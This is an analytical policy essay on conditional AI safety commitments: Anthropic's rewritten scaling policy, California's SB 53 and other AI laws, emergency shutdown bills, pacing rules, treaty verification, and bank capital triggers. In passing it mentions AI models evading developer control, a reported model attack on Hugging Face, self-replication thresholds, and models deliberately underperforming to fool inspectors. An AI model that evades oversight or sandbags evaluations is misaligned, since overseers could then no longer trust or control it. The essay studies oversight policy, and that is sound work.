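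The main additions were the regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious, yet achievable". One goal was to outperform the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty at finding jailbreaks. Another was to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The company will grade its own progress towards the goals, but they are not binding. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the risk from other developers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

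In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will hold its own back until its safeguards match theirs.

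These conditions leave out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Even if each of five rivals independently had an 80 percent chance of being careful enough, the chance that all five were would be only about a third. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that its rivals were careful enough, which they have little reason to provide. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, OpenAI was too close behind for it to claim a clear lead.

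### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: ambiguous evidence, weak political support and requirements that no single company could meet.

Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would be a public event it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where it could neither rule out the danger nor prove it. Anthropic could still take precautions itself, as it did in 2025, but the ambiguity undermined its case for others to act. This is a good reason to doubt that thresholds will produce agreement, but it does not by itself justify requiring less of a company that may be creating the danger.

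The political reason for the rewrite is that governments had moved slowly and had come to put competitiveness and growth first. Anthropic thinks federal discussion of AI safety has yet to gain real traction. But Karnofsky does not see this as a recent development, and says the rewrite was mainly meant to correct flaws in the policy's design. Politics therefore better explains why the old policy was failing than why Anthropic replaced it when it did.

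The third reason matters most because it concerns the response itself. Anthropic says that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. In May 2025, however, Anthropic had written that it believed its required safeguards, which then included security against state-level thieves, were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later it said it could not promise that security alone. Karnofsky had been arguing for a rewrite since before the May version appeared. His view was not yet the company's, but the public statement did not mention any such doubt.

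Anthropic also argues more broadly that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen". The argument depends on three assumptions: that a rival would be more dangerous, that Anthropic's research needs a frontier model, and that a pause would persuade nobody. Karnofsky defends the last one. He expects that in the current climate a company that stopped to raise the alarm would look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

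He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could trust the other. He thinks some companies near the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right, no wording of a voluntary policy could have solved the problem, and Anthropic should have told its readers this in 2023.

### Whether it was ever a commitment

Most critics of the change don't say that Anthropic should have kept the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, thinks the policy was unworkable and that the company was right to abandon it. But he also thinks Anthropic should never have published it and should now answer for breaking its word. Mowshowitz takes a similar view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanks the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argues that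 the admission doesn't cancel the consequences.

One argument is that Anthropic's old policy committed it to nothing. If a company can change the conditions for a pause whenever it decides that pausing is a bad idea, then whether it pauses depends on whether its leaders want to. The thresholds then describe when the leaders expect to want a pause, which is useful to know but does not bind them.

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Hubinger's exchange with the critic is the best written evidence. He quoted the commitment to pause from the policy's second page and called the criticism "exceedingly lazy". After version 3.0, he replied that he had only been explaining where the lines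 were and had never said Anthropic would not move them.

People may have relied on these assurances when they chose whether to work at Anthropic, support it or stop opposing it. Ruben Bloom, who works with Habryka, recalls hearing in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. He says that when the company later did, people cited the scaling policy as the reason to trust it. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, says he never believed in the policy and asks others to notice how often such cynicism proves right. Karnofsky answers that he has seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who made decisions because of it. Most of the evidence is people's memories of conversations, but Hubinger's comments are on record, and others could reasonably have understood them as Habryka did.

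In his defence, Karnofsky says he never expected voluntary policies to produce a long pause. He wanted them to speed up work on safeguards, try out rules that governments might adopt and build agreement about the risks. He points out that his early writing included escape clauses. But the standard form of the commitment in his 2024 paper included a promise to delay development if necessary, so a reader could easily have taken delay as the rule and the escape clauses as rare exceptions. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

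Other defenders say that circumstances have changed. David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, thinks that voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024 as steps toward an international agreement, but that such an agreement is no longer plausible and racing is now better. Sam Bowman of Anthropic agreed with his assessment of voluntary commitments, and said that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop and was now working out which firm commitments have the most influence. Habryka replied that nobody can work this out by making firm commitments and then trying different ones, because a commitment isn't firm if the company is experimenting with it.

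Mowshowitz also notes that version 3.0 allows Anthropic to pass a threshold before any rival does, a change that the word "conditional" can obscure. The old escape clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards once a rival had passed the threshold or was about to. The old argument that its model would add little to a danger someone else had created does not apply when Anthropic is first.

A promise can be a commitment even if the company can revoke it. Anthropic could have revoked its promise to build ASL-3 safeguards, but it built them. If withdrawing a promise would hurt a company, the promise can still influence what the company does, until keeping it would hurt more. But in the two-period example, the benefit disappears if the company keeps its promise only about 65 percent of the time, and that calculation treats every broken promise as equally harmful. If companies break the promises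 attached to the most dangerous capabilities, the public could be worse off than if everything were restricted, even if companies keep far more than 65 percent of their promises.

### A mixed verdict from GovAI

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI first viewed version 3.0 negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They were never confident that Anthropic would keep its promise to pause, so they consider the loss of that promise less serious than others do.

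Williams and Freund compare three courses that Anthropic could have taken:

- It could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its rivals.
- It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came. This would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot.
- It could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else in return. They prefer this course.

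Karnofsky also objected to waiting and using the clause because he expected nobody to react, whereas some people imagined that invoking it would cause useful public alarm. He expected other developers to conclude that they could scrap their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient.

Williams and Freund still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Releasing such a model in breach of a promise would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. They don't expect the same reaction to a long report in which the company concludes that the risk is too high and then explains why it is going ahead. They also say it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to put in place the safeguards it still promises unconditionally.

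Their practical complaint is that Anthropic could have promised more at little cost. It could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for the goals on its roadmap, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Such promises are less exposed to time inconsistency than a promise to pause, because the company pays for them in small, roughly equal amounts over time instead of paying nothing for years and then a great deal at once.

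Whether the rewrite does more good than harm, they conclude, depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

### What has happened since

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it added that it remained free to pause in situations the policy did not cover. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when none of its promises requires a delay. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it adds no obligation.

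Other revisions changed who can check the company. Since late April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. In July the company stopped promising the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 people, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Both reasons are plausible, but fewer employees can now notice when the published report leaves something out.

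Anthropic quickly met two of the roadmap's goals. By 2 April it had launched its planned research projects on extreme security and finished an internal report on how its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both goals were easy to meet, though. Anthropic has since replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for carrying out the projects, which will be a better test.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a new model by six weeks, although no commitment required it to. Mowshowitz had promised in April to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is probably too short to qualify, but the delay counts against the harshest prediction, that the company would no longer let safety interfere with its business at all. It also fits the earlier calculation, in which a company accepts a short pause and avoids a long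 one.

Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. OpenAI, at least, was still using its 2025 cyber thresholds in November 2026.

Most companies had few firm commitments to weaken. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues published an assessment of twelve frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices among the twelve would still have scored only 52 percent. A specific capability threshold for pausing development was one of the most common omissions. METR had counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting, but such conditions can leave unclear what result would require a halt. A company with a vague condition never has to rewrite it,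 so Anthropic's retreat was visible partly because its commitments had been more specific than others'.

### Honouring the triggers of 2020

Companies can also escape a commitment more subtly, because people get used to each new model and a capability that would once have alarmed them seems ordinary by the time it arrives. Under one proposal to address this, developers would honour the triggers that people would have chosen if they had written if-then commitments in 2020.

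The 2020 triggers are attractive because people would have written them before they had a product to protect or anyone had billions of dollars at stake, when time inconsistency does the least damage. A developer that finds them absurd would at least have to explain what it has learned since, instead of letting its standards drift.

But the people of 2020 also knew much less. Anthropic has since revised even a trigger from 2023, which would have required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that succeeded at half of a list of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. In October 2024 it decided models with these abilities did not need such strong safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing. It said it had chosen the original trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat. A developer that honoured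 every old trigger would sometimes stop for a capability that has turned out to be manageable.

Nobody can establish what triggers people would have written in 2020, and each side would imagine the ones that suit it. Using triggers that someone did write down would be more practical. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 would apply to a model whose stolen weights would be a "massive boost" to a malicious AI developer, though it warned that this guess would probably change. Anyone can ask whether today's models meet that description and, if they do, what the company has learned that makes weaker safeguards acceptable. The company would not necessarily have to pause, but an outsider could judge whether its answer rests on evidence about the danger or only on the cost of responding to it.

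### Which responses the companies carried out

| Response | What happened |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | Carried out in May 2025, with a narrower security standard |
| OpenAI: safeguards for High biological capability | Carried out in July 2025 |
| Google DeepMind: preparation after early warnings | Begun in 2025, before the full response was due |
| OpenAI: stricter controls on Astra, a possibly Critical model | Carried out in August 2026 |
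| Anthropic: defining ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 | Capabilities described but not safeguards; promise dropped seven weeks before ASL-3 |
| Anthropic: a full safety case for AI that could replace an entry-level researcher | Dropped in February 2026, two weeks after the company said a crossing was becoming hard to rule out |
| Anthropic: security against states once AI greatly speeds up AI research | Dropped in February 2026, nine months before the company said it had met its threshold |
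| Anthropic: a pause if safeguards are not ready | Dropped in February 2026 |

Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it released the previous model. The report covered some of the same ground as the safety case. The threshold that Anthropic met in November also differs in its details from the one in version 2.2, and the company relied partly on forecasts, so it might have disputed that the old requirement applied. But under the old policy, it would at least have had to make that argument. Under the new one, it could announce that it had met the threshold without having to show that its security could keep out state attackers.

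The developers carried out the responses they could prepare while continuing to build and sell models. OpenAI's controls on Astra came closest to an exception because they interrupted work inside the company, but OpenAI released a restricted version within about a month. Anthropic had planned responses that might have required it to stop for a long time, but it dropped them before they fell due. No company has yet faced a published rule that clearly required a long halt, so it is still unknown whether one would comply.

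## Writing conditional restrictions into law and international agreements

If a law required a long pause, a company's rivals would have to pause too, and the company could not rewrite the rule when the time came to pause. In the earlier example, a company lost 5 units of value for each month of a pause and 20 if it broke its word, so it would accept a pause of up to four months. Suppose that 3 of the 5 units come from falling behind rivals. If the rivals have to pause too, the monthly loss falls to 2, and the company will accept up to ten months. With a fine for breaking the rule, it would accept an even longer pause.

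Anthropic's strongest reason for dropping its promise to pause was that one company cannot stop alone. Putting the restriction into law addresses this only for developers the law covers, and an American statute does not stop a Chinese developer. Legislators can also change the law, and the companies it restricts will be among those lobbying for changes.

### Coverage, reporting and restriction

AI laws contain several kinds of trigger. A coverage trigger determines which companies or models the law applies to, usually by training compute or revenue. A reporting trigger requires a developer to tell the government about an event or a risk. A restriction trigger limits what the developer may do with a model, and a law without one lacks the restriction that an if-then commitment requires.

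California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets clear triggers for coverage and reporting. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text on Counsel Stack. They also send the state confidential summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

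The law defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the wording, which covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
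- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

No test score corresponds to this definition, and it leaves out some very large harms. For example, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimated $12 billion a year in added ransomware damage, which would come from attacks costing about $4 million each. All of that damage could fall outside the definition, because no single attack comes near $1 billion and a gang that directs the model is providing human oversight.

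SB 53 gives legal force to companies' own commitments. An analysis by the California Assembly says a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier safety framework. A developer that ignores its framework therefore breaks the law. But it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented it.

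The duty to comply may encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since specific promises are easier to break. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just large enough to face the full set of duties.

### What the other laws require

According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation.

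Stronger versions came close to becoming law. In 2024 California's legislature approved SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act included a similar ban when the legislature first passed it in 2025, but the final version omitted it. Both bans depended on a judgement about risk and did not specify which test results would prohibit release.

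The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, is closer to an if-then commitment. Signatories define levels of risk, partly by capability, and decide which levels are acceptable. They may go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

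| Law | Who is covered | What triggers a report | What triggers a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Critical safety incidents | Whatever the developer's own framework says |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, on similar terms | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | No fixed capability |
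| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | No fixed capability |
| EU AI Act and code | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on the harm | Risk above the level the company has called acceptable, or a decision by the Commission |

None of these laws requires a specific restriction when a model reaches a measured capability. The EU comes closest, but each company that signs the code sets its own thresholds.

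One reason to start with transparency laws is that they generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policies, which is why Ziosi describes SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma. Amodei gives a similar account of Anthropic's position in 2023 and 2024, when it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law at that point might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. The evidence from transparency laws has quasi-option value only if someone can still act on it, and these laws mostly leave that to future legislation.

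### Who could stop a model

Several 2026 proposals would supply the missing step. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* compared three of them on 23 November, when none had become law.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kill switch" bill (July) | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Department of Homeland Security | Shut down or limit the model |
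| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Suspend the model's release or use |
| California's recommendations (18 November) | An emergency | The state | Immediate shutdown |
| California's recommendations (18 November) | AI that can design its own successor | The state | Cap its development and use |
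| SAFE AI Act outline (19 November) | A "serious and immediate danger" | The federal government | Stop the model |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the kill-switch bill days after news that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for a company without a working shutdown mechanism and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. A company that defied an order for 30 days could owe $600 million, so this penalty might change a large developer's decision. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the rules covered.

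Anthropic's draft is the most detailed about who may act. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators from a Commerce Department registry would examine the laboratories. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other department, agency or official could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

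An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* said the draft reflected proposals the company had advocated since June. But the draft's trigger, as reported, is much narrower than the one Amodei described that month. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which a regulator can ground for failing safety tests without first showing that a crash is imminent. Under his proposal, models above a compute threshold would undergo independent tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block any that posed "unacceptable risks".

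In November Amodei went further, with five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of automated research, to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly developing more capable AI without people), and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. These last two principles call for restrictions before a catastrophe is imminent, which the October draft does not appear to allow.

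California's recommendations follow an executive order from September. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state should set baseline standards instead of the companies, and independent testers should check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also have to prepare verified ways to shut down their models. Newsom is recommending some of what he vetoed in 2024. He leaves office in January, and the governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature on the proposals.

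The federal proposals overlap. Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published the outline of the SAFE AI Act a day after California's announcement. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a second House bill, the FRONTIER Act, which began in July with audits, incident reports and duties that depend on a developer's size. The News International says the bill would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. An update in November added penalties for near misses.

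Senate negotiators considered a duty of care for AI companies and a government power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed an unconditional ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026), and Sanders also wants a pause on advanced AI. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, notes that Sanders will be in the Senate majority when he tries again in January. A ban would avoid the argument over what to do when a model crosses a capability threshold. But regulators would still need to judge, before a model existed, whether a training run was likely to produce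 superintelligence, so a ban, like a conditional restriction, needs an indicator and a safety margin.

### Whether imminent danger comes too late

One objection to an emergency power is that officials can use it only once the emergency has begun. "Imminent" doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, but a judge would probably want strong evidence before calling a danger imminent. In the earlier scoring example, waiting for a 90 percent chance of danger was worse than restricting every model without testing.

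The procedure also takes time. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator has up to three days to notify the department, which must then prepare a case for a judge to hear. That may be quick enough when a company is about to release a model and can wait, but it is too slow once a model has escaped or someone has stolen its weights. The reported harm from the Hugging Face attack fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the attack might not have met the standard even though it was the clearest warning of the year.

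Supporters of a high bar can answer that shutting down a widely used model does great damage of its own, and that testing and reporting rules exist to catch problems earlier. That damage justifies requiring strong evidence for a shutdown, but not withholding the power to order milder measures. By the earlier cut-off rule, safeguards that impose little burden are worth requiring at a much lower probability of danger than a shutdown is. A law could let regulators require tighter security or limit internal use on early evidence, and keep the court order for emergencies.

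Bureau of AI objects that the triggers in California's recommendations and the SAFE AI Act outline depend on judgement rather than measurement. Whoever holds the power will have to interpret the triggers under pressure. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found the same gap in industry frameworks, which lack clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

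Writing a test score into a statute would not solve this, because tests saturate within months and legislatures take years to act. An agency could instead maintain a list of current tests, much as the kill-switch bill leaves the details to an agency. The law could then require a developer whose model passes a listed test to show that its safeguards are adequate before going further. The test result would shift the burden of proof to the developer, and officials would still have some room to deal with a bad test.

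### Whether officials would abuse the power

A vague power is also easy to misuse. An administration could suspend the models of a company that had criticised it, or threaten to do so, and say the evidence was secret. Quick decisions can do a lot of damage even when officials act in good faith. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was aimed only at foreign nationals but cut off every customer for more than two weeks.

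Anthropic therefore had a recent reason to want a judge involved and other agencies excluded. Amodei's June proposal also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These are reasonable safeguards against abuse, but they slow the response. One compromise would let an official immediately order a suspension that would lapse after a few days unless a court extended it. None of the summaries of the 2026 proposals describes this arrangement.

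The companies could also misuse the process. Anthropic drafted a bill that would regulate its own industry, itself included, and override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If Congress passed it, developers might face fewer duties in ordinary times in exchange for an emergency power that almost never applied.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations opposed such a trade in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked for mandatory government standards, compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Representative Jacobs likewise describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor. Companies prefer one national rule because it is simpler to follow, which is a fair argument if the rule is at least as strong as the state laws it replaces.

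### Rules that set the pace

Emergency powers deal with one dangerous model at a time, while pacing would slow the arrival of every model above a given capability. Lifland and colleagues describe four ways the US government could pace development, each of which would require measuring something different.

| Option | Illustrative rule | What the government has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers | How companies use their computing power |
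| Compute shares | At least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research published in full | The same, plus AI capabilities to adjust the shares |
| Limit on AI used for research | Companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Which models do research, and when their training ended |
| Limit on risk | Less than 1 percent existential risk per month | The probability of catastrophe |

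The compute shares would leave 5 percent of a company's computing power for training more capable models and everything else. Auditors would check that the company published the code and results from its safety research share, so they would not have to decide what counts as safety research. Publication would also give the company little reason to use that share for secret work on capabilities. The government would raise or lower the shares as it measured progress, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the response would be gradual.

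The nine-month rule doesn't depend on a capability test. At the present rate of 14 index points a year, the models doing research would trail the newest ones by about 10.5 points, and if that rate doubled, they would trail by about 21. The rule would therefore become stricter as AI research accelerated, even if every test had saturated. A company might evade it by disguising which model had done the work, or by improving an old model without calling it new training.

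Lifland and colleagues prefer the risk limit, which would let a company move fast when it had good evidence of safety and require it to slow down when it did not. But nobody can measure existential risk to within 1 percent, and they acknowledge that subjective assessments are more open to government malice or incompetence. The illustrative figure is also very high, since a company that stayed just under it for a year would run about an 11 percent chance of an existential catastrophe.

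Computing power and training dates are hard to abuse as measures because regulators can check them fairly objectively, but they are weak indicators of how dangerous a model is. A judgement of risk addresses the danger directly but gives officials and assessors far more discretion.

### What companies have asked for and promised

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to pace automated AI development. The passage that Lifland and colleagues quote does not specify a capability level that would trigger a slowdown. The letter still weakens the claim that developers will always oppose limits on their work, because employees of competing companies asked for tools that could restrict all of them.

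The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in the autumn and included pledges to work with independent evaluators. Evaluators with good access could make a future restriction much easier to check. An accord is weaker than a statute because a company can withdraw from it or interpret it in its own favor. ARI made this complaint about the laboratories' recent transparency pledges, which it said "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

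Companies could agree among themselves to stop at a shared threshold, which would reduce each one's fear of falling behind. But an agreement between competitors to hold back products may violate antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's approval. The agreement also would not bind any company that refused to sign.

### A treaty with a trigger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a conditional treaty. Development above a compute threshold would require audits of the models, their security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

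The United States and China have taken a much smaller step. Amodei refers to White House action in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. An incident would trigger a report, but neither country would have to restrict anything in response. Amodei wants the United States to seek further coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

The United States and China may already nearly agree on what counts as a catastrophe. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that the harm scale in SB 53 is consistent with the most severe tier in China's plan for natural disasters. It adds that a Chinese AI safety framework recognises both weapons misuse and loss of control. Agreement on the harm would help negotiators, but they would still need a shared test for the capabilities that could lead to it.

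The same capability threshold would also affect the United States and China differently. Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average. If both countries promised to stop at the threshold, American companies would stop first, and Chinese companies would catch up about seven months later. The United States would give up its lead immediately in exchange for a promise that China would have to keep later, when breaking it would put China ahead.

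Lifland and colleagues think the gap would close more slowly than this, because the American models that Chinese companies could distil or steal would be less capable. They therefore argue for starting with domestic rules and turning them into an international agreement as early as possible. A treaty could also require each country to delay its newest models by the same number of months, which would slow both without making the leader wait for the other.

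### What each side would have to check

A government considering such a treaty would want to know about any dangerous models on the other side, including unreleased ones, because companies may never release their most capable models.

| Promise | What inspectors would need | What a cheat could hide |
|---|---|---|
| No training above a compute threshold | The location of large data centres and records of how they use their chips | A secret data centre, or one large run divided among several sites |
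| Stop at a given capability | Access to internal models, with enough time and computing power to test them properly | A stronger model that inspectors never see, or deliberate underperformance |
| Use only older models for research | Logs showing which models do the work | A new model under an old name |
| Keep dangerous weights secure | Security audits and tests by skilled attackers | A theft, or a copy passed to the military |

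Large data centres are hard to conceal because they use so much electricity, but inspectors cannot tell from power use whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. A model's capabilities are even harder to verify. An inspector who can test a rival's best model thoroughly may also be able to steal it or learn how it works, so each government has a legitimate reason to refuse the access that the other needs. Inspectors could run agreed tests on equipment that stays in the host country and take away only the scores, although both sides would then have to trust the equipment.

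The inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 20 if the other side finds out and abandons the treaty. Cheating then brings an expected loss once the chance of detection exceeds one in three. If the country instead expects undetected cheating to bring a decisive military advantage worth 100, the chance of detection has to exceed 83 percent. A treaty is therefore easier to enforce if its threshold is well below the most dangerous capabilities, where a secret lead is still worth fairly little.

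## How pre-agreed triggers have worked in banking, pandemic finance and fisheries

No law or treaty yet requires a specific restriction when an AI model reaches a measured capability, so evidence about how binding triggers work must come from other fields. American bank regulators have used one since the early 1990s, the World Bank tried one for pandemics, and fisheries managers in many countries apply them every year.

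### Bank capital

A bank's capital is roughly the value of its assets minus what it owes. Losses reduce this capital first. Once it is gone, further losses fall on depositors or, in the United States, on the insurance fund run by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In the 1980s regulators often let insolvent banks stay open in the hope that they would recover, a practice called forbearance. About 2,900 banks and savings institutions closed or needed financial help between 1980 and 1994.

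In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, a set of restrictions that take effect by law as a bank's capital ratios fall.

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% to 10% | Needs a waiver to take brokered deposits |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | No dividends, limits on growth, a plan to restore capital |
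| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Limits on executives' pay and, usually, an order to raise capital |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Closure, normally within 90 days |

Two other ratios count towards the middle categories. Brokered deposits are a volatile source of money, and the limit on them stops a weak bank from trying to grow out of trouble by taking larger risks.

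Congress could have adopted an earlier trigger. In 1991 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, proposed a "tripwire" system, a term Karnofsky later used for AI. The first tripwire would have applied when an apparently healthy bank engaged in unsafe practices, because by the time capital fell it was often too late to help. The 1991 law called for numerical standards for earnings and loan quality. But *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, recounts that Congress dropped that requirement in 1994 after concerns about the burden on banks. Regulators issued flexible guidelines instead, and all but one agency rarely enforced them.

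For years the capital triggers seemed to work well. The number of undercapitalized institutions fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, and none failed between June 2004 and January 2007, according to GAO. A strong economy was part of the reason, so the rule had not yet been seriously tested.

### How much warning the ratios gave

Between January 2006 and March 2010, 489 banks fell below the minimum capital levels, and 291 of them had failed by the end of 2010. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), which covers a slightly different period, counts 270 banks that failed after going through prompt corrective action. All 270 caused losses to the insurance fund. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for banks that failed without setting off the trigger. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated the benefit of the process at one to three percentage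 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

Supervisors had known about most of these banks for much longer.

| Signal | Median time before failure |
|---|---|
| Bank appears on a regulator's watch list | 631 days |
| Examiners give an overall rating of 3 out of 5 (5 is worst) | 508 days |
| Examiners lower the overall rating to 4 or 5 | 275 days |
| Bank becomes undercapitalized | 107 days |

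The figures come from different samples, and each covers only the failed banks that gave the signal. They measure how early a warning came but not how often it was false. The inspectors general also counted 679 banks that examiners had rated 4 or 5 but that never became undercapitalized, and only 25 of those failed. Extending the capital rule's trigger to these banks would have raised the share of failures it caught from 90 percent to 97 percent, but lowered the share of restricted banks that failed from 60 percent to 27 percent. The main gain would have been several months of extra time. Some of the 679 probably survived because supervisors stepped in, so these figures probably overstate the share of false alarms.

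Capital was a late warning sign because it falls only after a bank records its losses. Of 45 national banks that failed between January 2008 and July 2010, nearly all had comfortably exceeded the "well capitalized" level a year earlier. Of 108 failed banks that the inspectors general examined, 20 dropped straight from the top two categories into the bottom one, although the rule's designers had expected banks to fall one category at a time, giving each set of restrictions a chance to work.

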